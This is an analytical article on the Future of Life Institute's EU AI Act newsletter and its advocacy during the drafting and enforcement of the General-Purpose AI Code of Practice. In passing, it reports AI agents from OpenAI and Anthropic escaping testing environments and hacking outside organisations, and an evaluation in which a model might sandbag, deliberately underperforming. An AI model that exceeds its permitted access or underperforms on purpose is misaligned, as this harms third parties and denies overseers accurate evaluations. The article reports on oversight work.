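# The Future of Life Institute's EU AI Act Newsletter and its advocacy on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

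## The newsletter, its publisher and the Code of Practice

*The EU AI Act Newsletter* is a fortnightly publication on the European Union's artificial intelligence law. It is edited by Risto Uuk and published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. From autumn 2024 to summer 2025, the newsletter covered the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document on how companies such as OpenAI and Google can meet their duties under the law. FLI had a stake in the result because it was arguing for strict rules on the most capable models.

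### What the AI Act asks of model providers

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it covers AI systems in particular uses, such as recruitment or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The chapter imposes duties on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

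The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider: draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

A provider has additional duties if its model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a European Commission notice, lists examples such as cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and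 secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

The Act sorts models into this class mainly by how much computation was used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The law presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many, so developers train on thousands of chips at once.

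Lawmakers recognized that computation is only a proxy for a model's capabilities. The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding capability benchmarks. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the Commission can make such changes by delegated act. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can submit arguments that the model poses no systemic risk.

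### What a signature on the Code is worth

The Act requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but doesn't specify how many tests that takes, who should run them or what the provider must write down. European standards bodies are supposed to settle these questions eventually in harmonised standards, which are technical norms written at the Commission's request, but these take years to produce. The Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* describes the Code as a bridge until the standards are ready.

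A code of practice, however, has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Under Article 53, as summarised by Taylor Wessing (2025), providers may for the time being rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the general duties. Article 55, in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, allows the same for the systemic-risk duties, but only "until a harmonised standard is published". Compliance with a standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity" with the duties the standard covers, which means the law treats the provider as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. A signatory to the Code has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission still decides whether it does.

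A company may lawfully decline to sign the Code, but Article 55 then requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission also assesses. Latham & Watkins' guide *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that signatories can still be fined, though the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, will take their commitments into account when it sets the amount. The guide adds that the AI Office may in practice expect non-signatories to reach a comparable standard, even though holding them to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary character. If so, the wording of the Code mattered even to companies with no intention of signing, which helps to explain why they fought over it.

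The same guide states that the EU's endorsement gave the Code "general validity", which seems to be an overstatement. The endorsement of August 2025 was only an assessment that the Code was adequate. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, make that assessment. The Commission may then give a code general validity through a separate implementing act, a binding measure with its own voting procedure.

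### How the Code came about

The AI Office organised the drafting, but the independent experts it appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups wrote the text. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three worked on systemic risk, covering risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. Most of the groups were therefore working on rules that, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), concern only "a small number of providers".

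| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Consultation closes with almost 430 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary, with nearly 1,000 participants |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft; comments due by 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, after 354 written submissions on the first; comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with 2 commitments for all providers and 16 for systemic-risk models only; comments due by 30 March |
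| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | AI Office publishes the Code |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission and AI Board endorse it as adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start to apply to new models |

Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and the working group meetings fell within that period. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and the Commission promised to share the minutes with all plenary participants. In the last round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on other companies' models.

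Missing the May deadline had no automatic penalty, but if no adequate code had existed by 2 August 2025, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to impose its own common rules. The final text came out about three weeks before that date.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter centres on a standard form in which a provider documents its model. The Copyright chapter commits signatories, among other things, to use web crawlers that obey rightsholders' machine-readable opt-outs. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories must maintain a written framework for managing those risks, send the AI Office a report on each model before release and report serious incidents by set deadlines. FLI's demands mainly concerned this chapter.

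Companies can sign some chapters and not others. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

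The text is not fixed for good, either: the European Commission's *General FAQ* promises a review at least every two years.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and in extreme cases have a model withdrawn from the market. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

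A July 2026 law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation. The deal behind it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later. The delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the law was still being negotiated.

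Staffing is the tighter constraint. McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The think tank Pour Demain, in a study cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, publicly confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but did not name any companies.

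Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both had hacked into outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the Euronews story in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

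It is unclear whether the Act covers such cases. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the incidents. In late November the Commission was still gathering facts. It had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to the news outlet Rapporteur, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

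### The institute and its newsletter

FLI was founded in 2014 and works on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons through policy work, grants and public campaigns. Outside policy circles, it is best known for a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In the description of the audio edition, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, FLI lists two priorities in Europe: promoting the beneficial development of AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. It appears in the EU's transparency register of organisations that seek to influence EU policy. It continued to lobby on the AI Act after the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) concerns the procedure the AI Office will use to enforce the rules on AI systems.

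Uuk, who edited the newsletter, was also FLI's Head of EU Policy and Research when the Code came out. The hundredth issue appeared on 20 April 2026. The date of the first is less clear. Issues 81 (July 2025) to 100 came out about fifteen days apart on average, and at that pace the newsletter would have started in the spring of 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Longer breaks in the early years would mean an earlier start.

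The newsletter's format has changed little. An issue opens with a line that names FLI as publisher, then covers official steps under one heading and other people's articles and studies under a second, "Analyses". The first heading was "Legislative Process" until at least August 2026. By October it was "Developments", and the publication had been renamed *The EU AI Act: Newsletter & Podcast*. Each item is a single paragraph that names the author or outlet and summarises the piece.

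Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (October 2026) is typical. It has six items: two POLITICO reports, a New York Times investigation, a European Parliament briefing on AI and crime, a think tank paper on ChatGPT and an essay from the Finnish fund Sitra on whether humans will keep control of AI. Uuk adds no verdict of his own to any of them. His contribution as editor is the choice of items and of what to keep from each. The items can include FLI's own work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* summarises a guide to the Act's transparency rules from FLI's website, in the same style as the other analyses, and attributes it to FLI.

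There is also an audio version, narrated by TYPE III AUDIO, with episodes of eight to ten minutes.

The readership figures come from FLI, which publishes them in a sign-up box on its website about the Act. The number has grown from over 36,000 on Jones's page *Italian* (2024), which has a 2025 copyright line, to over 40,000 on Uuk's page *The AI Act* (2021), which has a 2026 copyright line. FLI also uses the box to call the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers", but neither page breaks the subscribers down by profession, and the totals don't measure how many subscribers make policy or read each issue.

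The website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, is a larger operation than the newsletter by FLI's own numbers. According to the October issue, more than 60,000 professionals use the site's most popular resources every week. Visitors can check which duties apply to them with a compliance tool, read guides for small businesses and a summary of the Code, or browse the full law in the AI Act Explorer, where FLI has placed the Act's definitions beside the terms they define.

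The site is titled "EU Artificial Intelligence Act" and has a .eu address, so a hurried visitor could take it for an official one. FLI states at the foot of the page that it maintains the site and gives its transparency register number. The menu at the top has an "About us" link but does not mention the institute.

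## What the Future of Life Institute wanted from the Code

FLI's demands on general-purpose models predate the Code. In July 2023, as the European Parliament and the Council of member state governments entered final negotiations on the AI Act, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out what the institute wanted in the law.

Above all, they wanted accredited outside auditors to test general-purpose systems for dangerous capabilities, possible use in weapons and harm to society as a whole. A provider would not be allowed to release a system until the auditors had certified it. The Council's text relied on internal control, under which a company checks itself. Brakel and Uuk thought this was too weak for systems whose abilities surprise their own developers. For example, GPT-3 was built to generate text but turned out to be able to do three-digit arithmetic. They added that OpenAI and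 Anthropic had both acknowledged the need for independent audits before release.

FLI also wanted most of the burden to fall on the original developer, which chooses the data and design and has the money to comply. A small European firm that builds a product on someone else's model can do little about flaws in that model. The Council's draft would have exempted providers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions. FLI asked lawmakers to delete the clause because a large company could use it to push its duties onto its customers. FLI wanted providers to run "know your customer" checks like those in banking, and to restrict or withdraw access when a customer's use became risky. Providers would also build in automatic logs so that customers could report dangerous events to them.

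Brakel and Uuk also asked for a central EU body that would be told about systems still in development and give vetted researchers access to finished ones. They urged lawmakers to put the rules for these models in the Act itself rather than leave them to later measures. The Act as passed left open who should test the models, so the Code was the next place to press for external assessment, meaning evaluation of a model's risks by people independent of its provider.

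### The argument that safety rules won't hold Europe back

Brakel and Uuk also responded to the worry that strict rules would leave Europe further behind, arguing that "investment in computational power, data and talent, not regulation" would decide how AI developed there. They noted that London had more AI talent than Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Amsterdam combined, and that OpenAI had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom.

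The AI Act did not yet exist when those gaps opened, so it can't have caused Europe's position in 2023. Strict rules could still widen the gaps later, because investors and researchers may take regulation into account when they choose where to go. Europe could lose some computing power to a poorly drafted law even if it badly needs more.

The paper's other evidence comes from commercial aviation, where the risk of dying fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5 percent a year. Brakel and Uuk credited heavy regulation with a "race to the top" in safety and thought European AI developers could build a similar reputation. The figures show that a heavily regulated industry can grow while becoming safer, but they don't show that regulation caused either change. The analogy is also weaker on the commercial value of safety than on safety itself. Airlines can sell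 more tickets by being safe because their customers are the people who die in a crash, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack are mostly not the model's customers, so a provider may earn little by protecting them. That weak incentive is itself a reason to regulate, since the market won't supply the protection.

In May 2025, with the Code overdue, Uuk returned to the theme in an article with Sten Tamkivi, an Estonian technology investor. They argued that Europe should cut real red tape and keep its AI safeguards. That requires a way to tell the two apart, and the 2023 paper suggests asking whether a duty falls on the few developers who can afford it or on the many small firms downstream. The Code's safety chapter passes this test easily, since it applies to only a handful of companies. The test is less helpful for the transparency and copyright duties, which also apply to small model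 developers.

### Research published during the drafting

FLI took part in the drafting of the Code as a stakeholder. A search found no written comments from it on the three drafts, though it may have sent some, so it is unknown what changes it asked the chairs to make from one draft to the next. The closest substitutes are two studies that Uuk wrote with academic colleagues. One is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft came out, and the other 22 November, six days before comments on that draft were due.

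The later of the two bears on which risks the Code should list. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) searched three academic databases for work on AI that used phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal harm". Three researchers screened 1,781 documents and kept 86. The team drew 13 categories of risk from these, along with 50 sources of risk, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility for harm. The categories include loss of control and warfare, as well as discrimination, fundamental rights, the environment, the economy and the concentration of power. Another category covers harm to animals and the creation of AI capable of suffering.

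Uuk and colleagues described their work as purely descriptive and did not judge how plausible any of the risks were, so the 13 categories are not a list of what FLI wanted from the Code. The categories were also a first version, based on a rapid reading of the 86 documents. The search covered only English-language work and relied on particular terms, so it could easily have missed a study of biased hiring software that never used a phrase like "societal harm".

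The breadth of the list is still interesting because the Code's third draft moved risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of optional considerations. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, objected to this change. FLI did not sign it. FLI also did not sign the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which more than forty organisations sent on 9 July. Yet Uuk argued against delay in print the next day, so a missing signature is poor evidence that FLI disagreed with a letter.

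The earlier study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), bears on what the Code should require companies to do. The team collected 37 possible measures from the literature and cut the list to 27 after a workshop in California in June 2024. They approached 303 experts, of whom 76 replied. Each expert rated, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whether each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas: critical sectors such as infrastructure; democratic processes; weapons and public health; and discrimination. Each also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

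Eight measures did well on both counts. The ranges below show the lowest and highest agreement across the risk areas.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
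| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused company governance | 59–79% |
| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits in their top ten. FLI had asked for something similar in 2023, and experts from outside the institute now supported it. Many commented that auditors could bring an unbiased view. Some warned that standard evaluation methods did not exist, that auditors might lack independence or expertise, and that audits alone could miss slow or complex harms.

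The survey's sample doesn't represent experts in general, because the researchers chose whom to approach, partly from their own professional networks. Only six respondents (7.9 percent) worked in industry, although about 52 of the 303 experts approached did, so industry experts responded at less than half the overall rate. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have missed practical knowledge about feasibility as a result. They also report that at least 91 percent of experts considered each measure technically feasible. But respondents registered doubt by choosing a separate "not feasible" option, and choosing a different answer is weaker evidence of feasibility than a considered judgement that a measure can work.

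The wording of the questions matters more, because respondents had to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. That is a sensible way to compare measures on their merits, but it leaves out much of what companies and regulators disagree about, such as cost, delay and the supply of qualified auditors. The survey therefore supports the claim that good audits would help, but it can't show that a mandatory audit in 2025 would have been a good one.

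There is no sign so far that either study shaped the text. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, the chairs credited "the evolving literature on AI governance" only in general terms. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who co-wrote the survey, was involved in the Code, but a footnote states that the study began earlier and was unrelated to that role. The final Code differed from what the experts had rated on at least one point. They had rated limits set by a third party, whereas the think tank The Future Society, quoted in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, complained that companies set the thresholds for unacceptable risk themselves.

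### The case for finishing on time

By July 2025 the dispute had moved from the content of the Code to whether the rules should start. The heads of 46 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) urged the Commission to refuse. The article came out on 10 July, hours before the Code. Laura Caroli, a former adviser in the European Parliament, was by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

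They pointed out that the duties came from the Act, not the Code, and that companies had known the start date since mid-2024. Fines would not start for another year, and until then a company that fell short could expect discussions with the regulator. The strictest rules would apply to only a few providers, many of which had already published safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models and what it will do about dangerous ones. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry practice. They argued that a delay would penalise the firms that had prepared in good faith.

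The point about timing is only partly convincing, since a company could know the date in 2024 without knowing what would satisfy the AI Office. The year without fines is a better answer, because it gave companies time to adjust after seeing the final text.

Two of the article's claims are also in some tension. Caroli and Uuk wrote that successive drafts had "substantially weakened" the Code, but they also gave its closeness to existing practice as a reason for companies to accept it. If the Code requires little beyond what leading companies already do, it is easy to follow but won't make those companies much safer. It can still hold them to their own promises when competition tempts them to cut corners, and bring laggards up to the same level. That is a real benefit, but a much smaller one than the mandatory certification FLI had wanted two years earlier.

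The authors were also unhappy with the process. They called the providers' separate workshops understandable, but complained that civil society "did not benefit from this treatment". The chairs had planned workshops for civil society too, so the complaint may be more about the quality of access than a complete lack of it. The article contains no specific demands about the list of risks, external assessment, incident reporting or publication.

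### Enforcement and liability

FLI became much more specific once the Commission began writing its enforcement procedures. In April 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) commented on the rules for how the AI Office examines general-purpose models and penalises their providers.

Uuk welcomed the breadth of access in the draft. The Commission would be able to demand a model's weights, the numerical values it acquires in training, and every level of access the provider's own staff have. It could also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal how the evaluators were testing. To show why this matters, Uuk cited an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR had reported that its set-up was not robust to "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Uuk argued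 that the evaluators could not have caught sandbagging because they could see so little of the model's internal reasoning.

He asked for still deeper access, to versions of a model with and without its safeguards. Testing only the public version can hide what the model can do if someone removes the safeguards. He also wanted longer evaluations for riskier models, and he asked the Commission to publish a summary of the findings after each one, with trade secrets removed. He wanted civil society groups and independent researchers to be able to submit evidence during proceedings.

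Uuk's longest recommendation concerns the independence of the outside experts whom the Commission appoints as evaluators. Under the draft, their links with providers over the previous 12 months only had to be "taken into account". He proposed banning current ties to any provider, requiring public declarations of interests going back three years, and making evaluators wait 12 months before taking a job with a provider. From August 2028, a conflict of interest with any provider in the preceding year would automatically disqualify an expert.

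But until then, people could come straight from an AI company with no restriction based on their past work, which is laxer than the Commission's own draft. Uuk's reason was that the pool of qualified candidates "remains very limited". The concession is sensible, but the shortage counts against FLI's earlier demands. If Europe was short of independent evaluators in 2026, it would have struggled to certify every major model before release in 2023, or to provide the well-executed audits that the survey's respondents had to imagine.

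Uuk also wanted the Commission to be able to order emergency measures against models already on the market, including after formal proceedings have begun. He asked for clear rules on periodic penalties, which keep growing until a company complies, because a single fine may not end a continuing breach. He wanted the Commission to keep complainants' names confidential by default, since a firm that reports its model supplier could lose access to the model or face higher prices. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2026 comments on AI systems, Uuk and Eliška Andrš also asked for stronger protection of informants.

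Those procedures help only where the Act applies, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 raised doubts about whether it covers models still in testing. That September, Andrš (2026) argued in the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it to the public. It isn't clear whether FLI has adopted this position.

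Fines under the Act do not compensate people who have suffered harm, so liability is a separate matter. The Commission proposed a directive to harmonise the rules on compensation for damage from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Uuk discussed the renewed debate with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast from the online magazine Tech Policy Press. He said several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection when large companies' experiments go wrong. He was mostly reporting the legislators' views, but the concern fits FLI's older position. In 2023, Brakel and Uuk warned that firms building on a faulty model would face "significant barriers to seeking redress".

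## How the newsletter covered the drafts and the pushback

While FLI pressed for strict rules, its newsletter reported on the same negotiations. The first dispute it covered was over who would take part. Issue 56, of 8 July 2024, summarised a letter to the AI Office from seven members of the European Parliament (MEPs), including Benifei and Voss. They feared that the Commission would begin with model providers alone, which could let companies define the practices the regulator would later judge them by. POLITICO had published the letter, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*, a directory that reproduces the openings of the issues.

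Issue 59, in August, relayed a Euractiv report that eleven technology associations, whose members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, wanted at least two more weeks to answer the consultation on the Code. They argued that six weeks in the middle of summer was too short. The Commission moved the deadline to 18 September.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #60* summarised an op-ed about the choice of chairs by Kai Zenner, who worked for Voss, and the consultant Cornelia Kutterer. Some people worried that companies would commit only to the bare minimum, so Zenner and Kutterer wanted independent chairs with expertise. They also thought that internationally known experts could encourage companies from outside the EU to follow the Code.

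Issue 63 drew on Euractiv's account of the opening plenary on 30 September, where the Commission presented the first results of the consultation. When the chairs started work, providers and other stakeholders already disagreed on how much companies should disclose about their data and how they should assess risks.

### The three drafts

Issue 66, in December 2024, led with the first draft, and issue 68, in January, led with the second. In issue 73, in March, the third draft appeared below an item on the Act's new panel of scientific advisers. These reports cover the procedure well. Issue 68, for example, gives the number of written submissions on the first draft and mentions that participants also gave feedback through discussions and interactive polls.

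The newsletter's items on the drafts, and later on the finished Code, often follow the wording of the Commission's announcements closely. The examples below come from the European Commission's notices on the second and third drafts, its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, and a press release that PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

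| Issue | Commission | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | "particularly relevant for models which will be released after 2 August 2025" | "particularly relevant for models released after 2 August 2025" |
| 73 | "a more streamlined structure" | "a streamlined structure" |
| 82 | "designed to help industry comply" | "to help industry comply" |
| 83 | "bringing more transparency, safety and accountability" | "bringing enhanced transparency, safety and accountability" |

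A fortnightly digest can reasonably paraphrase official notices, which helps keep the dates and numbers right. But readers then get the Commission's flattering view of its own work without being told that the view is the Commission's. Issue 83 did tone down one claim. In the press release the new rules "mean" clearer information about training, while in the newsletter they only "aim to ensure" it.

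In issue 67, Uuk led with Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee's review of the first draft. The two Hugging Face reviewers liked much of the transparency and copyright material but thought the list of systemic risks focused too much on remote hazards. Uuk described this objection as the most significant one in the review, even though it conflicts with FLI's own priorities.

Issue 69 opened with a review that suited FLI better, by academics at the Leverhulme Centre for Future Intelligence in Cambridge. They found the second draft much improved but asked for stronger external assessment and more attention to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests. A developer can often make a model more capable by giving it more computation at that stage, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that computation.

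By the third draft, complaints were coming from both sides. On 12 March, Kroet (2025) reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* that the technology sector was still unhappy. At the end of the month, the headline of issue 74 featured people who thought the rules were becoming too weak.

That issue's title, "Human Rights Are Not Optional", closely resembles *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, an op-ed Tech Policy Press had published three days earlier. The op-ed objected that the draft made companies assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The draft had moved discrimination to the optional list.

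The subheading covered a separate protest by lawmakers who had helped shape the Act. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported for Fortune that they were worried the EU would give way to American companies and the Trump administration. According to the subheading, the changes "would exempt" companies like OpenAI and Google from key requirements. Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules*, which relays a Financial Times report on the same protest, has "could exempt". "Could" is safer because officials were still debating what to do.

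### Issue 77 and the investigation of Big Tech

The Future of Life Institute published *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* on 13 May 2025, eleven days after the legal deadline for the Code. The issue opened with an AI Office tender worth €9.08 million for outside help assessing general-purpose models. Contractors would model risks and build tests for the four compulsory risks in the third draft and for a fifth group, "sociotechnical" risks. The money would also pay for software to evaluate AI agents.

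The first analysis, "How Big Tech weakens rules on advanced AI", summarised an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. According to the newsletter, the groups concluded that large technology companies had played a large part in weakening the Code. Nearly half of the organisations invited to the providers' workshops were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon. About 350 organisations from civil society, academia and European business had fewer chances to take part and learned little about what happened in those workshops.

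The two groups also accused the companies of coordinating their message that the Code was "regulatory overreach" and would "stifle innovation". They pointed to help from the Trump administration, which had threatened tariffs against countries that fine American technology companies, and from the US Mission to the EU, which had reportedly pressured the Commission over the Code.

The complaint about access is fair, since the providers did have separate workshops with the chairs. The share of US companies is weaker evidence. A Stanford overview summarised in issue 60 counted eight models that had crossed the threshold for systemic risk, from Google, Meta, OpenAI and a few other companies, so American firms would dominate almost any useful meeting of leading developers.

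Evidence of access also doesn't prove that lobbying weakened the Code. That would require matching a company's request with a later change in the text and ruling out other reasons for the change. The newsletter's summary contains no such match and lacks an explanation of how the two groups gathered their evidence. It quotes Google's complaint that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. That complaint about numbers and the campaigners' claim about access could both be true, because a small minority of the roughly 1,000 participants had meetings that the others did not.

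The next item, a summary of a Euronews report by Cynthia Kroet, included the Commission's answer that all participants had had equal opportunities to engage. This is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops unless the Commission meant only that everyone could comment on every draft. The answer took up half a sentence in a piece mostly about something else, while the accusation had a full paragraph and its own heading.

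Kroet wrote mainly about whether American companies had lost interest in the Code under Trump. An AI Office official told her that the companies were still "very proactive", but couldn't say whether they were likely to sign. The Commission had not yet raised the possibility of letting companies commit to only part of the Code, as xAI did that summer.

The newsletter's summaries can repeat mistakes from the articles they draw on. The same issue, citing another Euronews article, reported that Spain had named 22 authorities to protect fundamental rights. A reader from Spain commented that the right number was 12 and linked to a government document.

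### The calls for a pause

By the time the newsletter discussed a pause in July 2025, the idea had support from governments as well as companies. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act* describes tentative backing from Czech and Polish officials. It also quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, which wanted to "stop the clock" because parts of the framework were missing only weeks before the rules applied. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the Commission's technology chief had supported delaying parts of the Act at a meeting of ministers.

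The open letter from company heads added to the pressure. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* names Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas and Siemens Energy among the signatories, and reports that the investment firm General Catalyst organised the campaign. The companies complained of unclear guidance and a late Code that, in their view, went beyond the law. The four named firms deal with large models mostly as customers, so the Code's duties would fall on their suppliers. The four firms probably had more at stake in the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

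On 4 July, the Commission rejected calls to delay the AI Act. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier: "there is no stop the clock. There is no grace period." Four days later, Issue 81 of the newsletter, "Pause the AI Act?", led with a summary of the Reuters story. It named Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML among the companies that wanted a delay. It also reported the Commission's plan to simplify digital rules later in the year. The issue received 163 likes in Uuk's archive, compared with 11 to 24 for each of the next eleven issues.

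Regnier's answer was less final than it sounded. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* linked the refusal to the Commission's legal obligation to keep to the deadlines. The Commission can't suspend a law by itself, but it can ask Parliament and the Council to change one. Aware of this, the signatories of the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* wrote to the three commissioners responsible for technology, industry and simplification, and targeted the planned simplification package.

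The newsletter tracked the move toward delaying the Act. In August it relayed a POLITICO report that the Commission would decide on a pause by the end of the month, and that the Swedish prime minister had already called for one. *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that a Commission official ruled out an "overall" moratorium in September, which left room for a partial one. By mid-November the newsletter's subheading was about an expected one-year delay to key parts of the Act.

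Issue 102 of The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) covered the deal that postponed the high-risk rules. The longest delay, to August 2028, was for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, objected in *The AI Omnibus* that some of the Act's most important safeguards had not even started to apply. The general-purpose duties had begun on time, so the companies lost on the Code but later saw other rules delayed.

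### From the final Code to GPT-5

Issue 82, on 21 July 2025, led with the finished Code. Issue 83 led with the start of the duties on 2 August and explained that the rules cover models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the computation at which the law presumes systemic risk.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* then turned to what the Code might achieve, summarising a piece by Lisa Soder of the think tank interface and Ema Prović, an official at the AI Office. They expected the Code to give the office its first view of how the leading developers manage risk. They said the office would need skilled staff to make use of this, and political backing to resist American pressure. They also wanted a formal way to keep the Code up to date.

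The same issue reported that OpenAI had asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed up to a parallel framework such as the Code. Signing the Code would then have reduced a company's obligations in California, giving companies another reason to sign and to care how much the text demanded.

Doubts about compliance came up quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the duties took effect for new models. In September, Uuk's subheading for issue 86 began "Concerns have been raised", without saying by whom. The concerns were about training data, which every provider has to summarise publicly.

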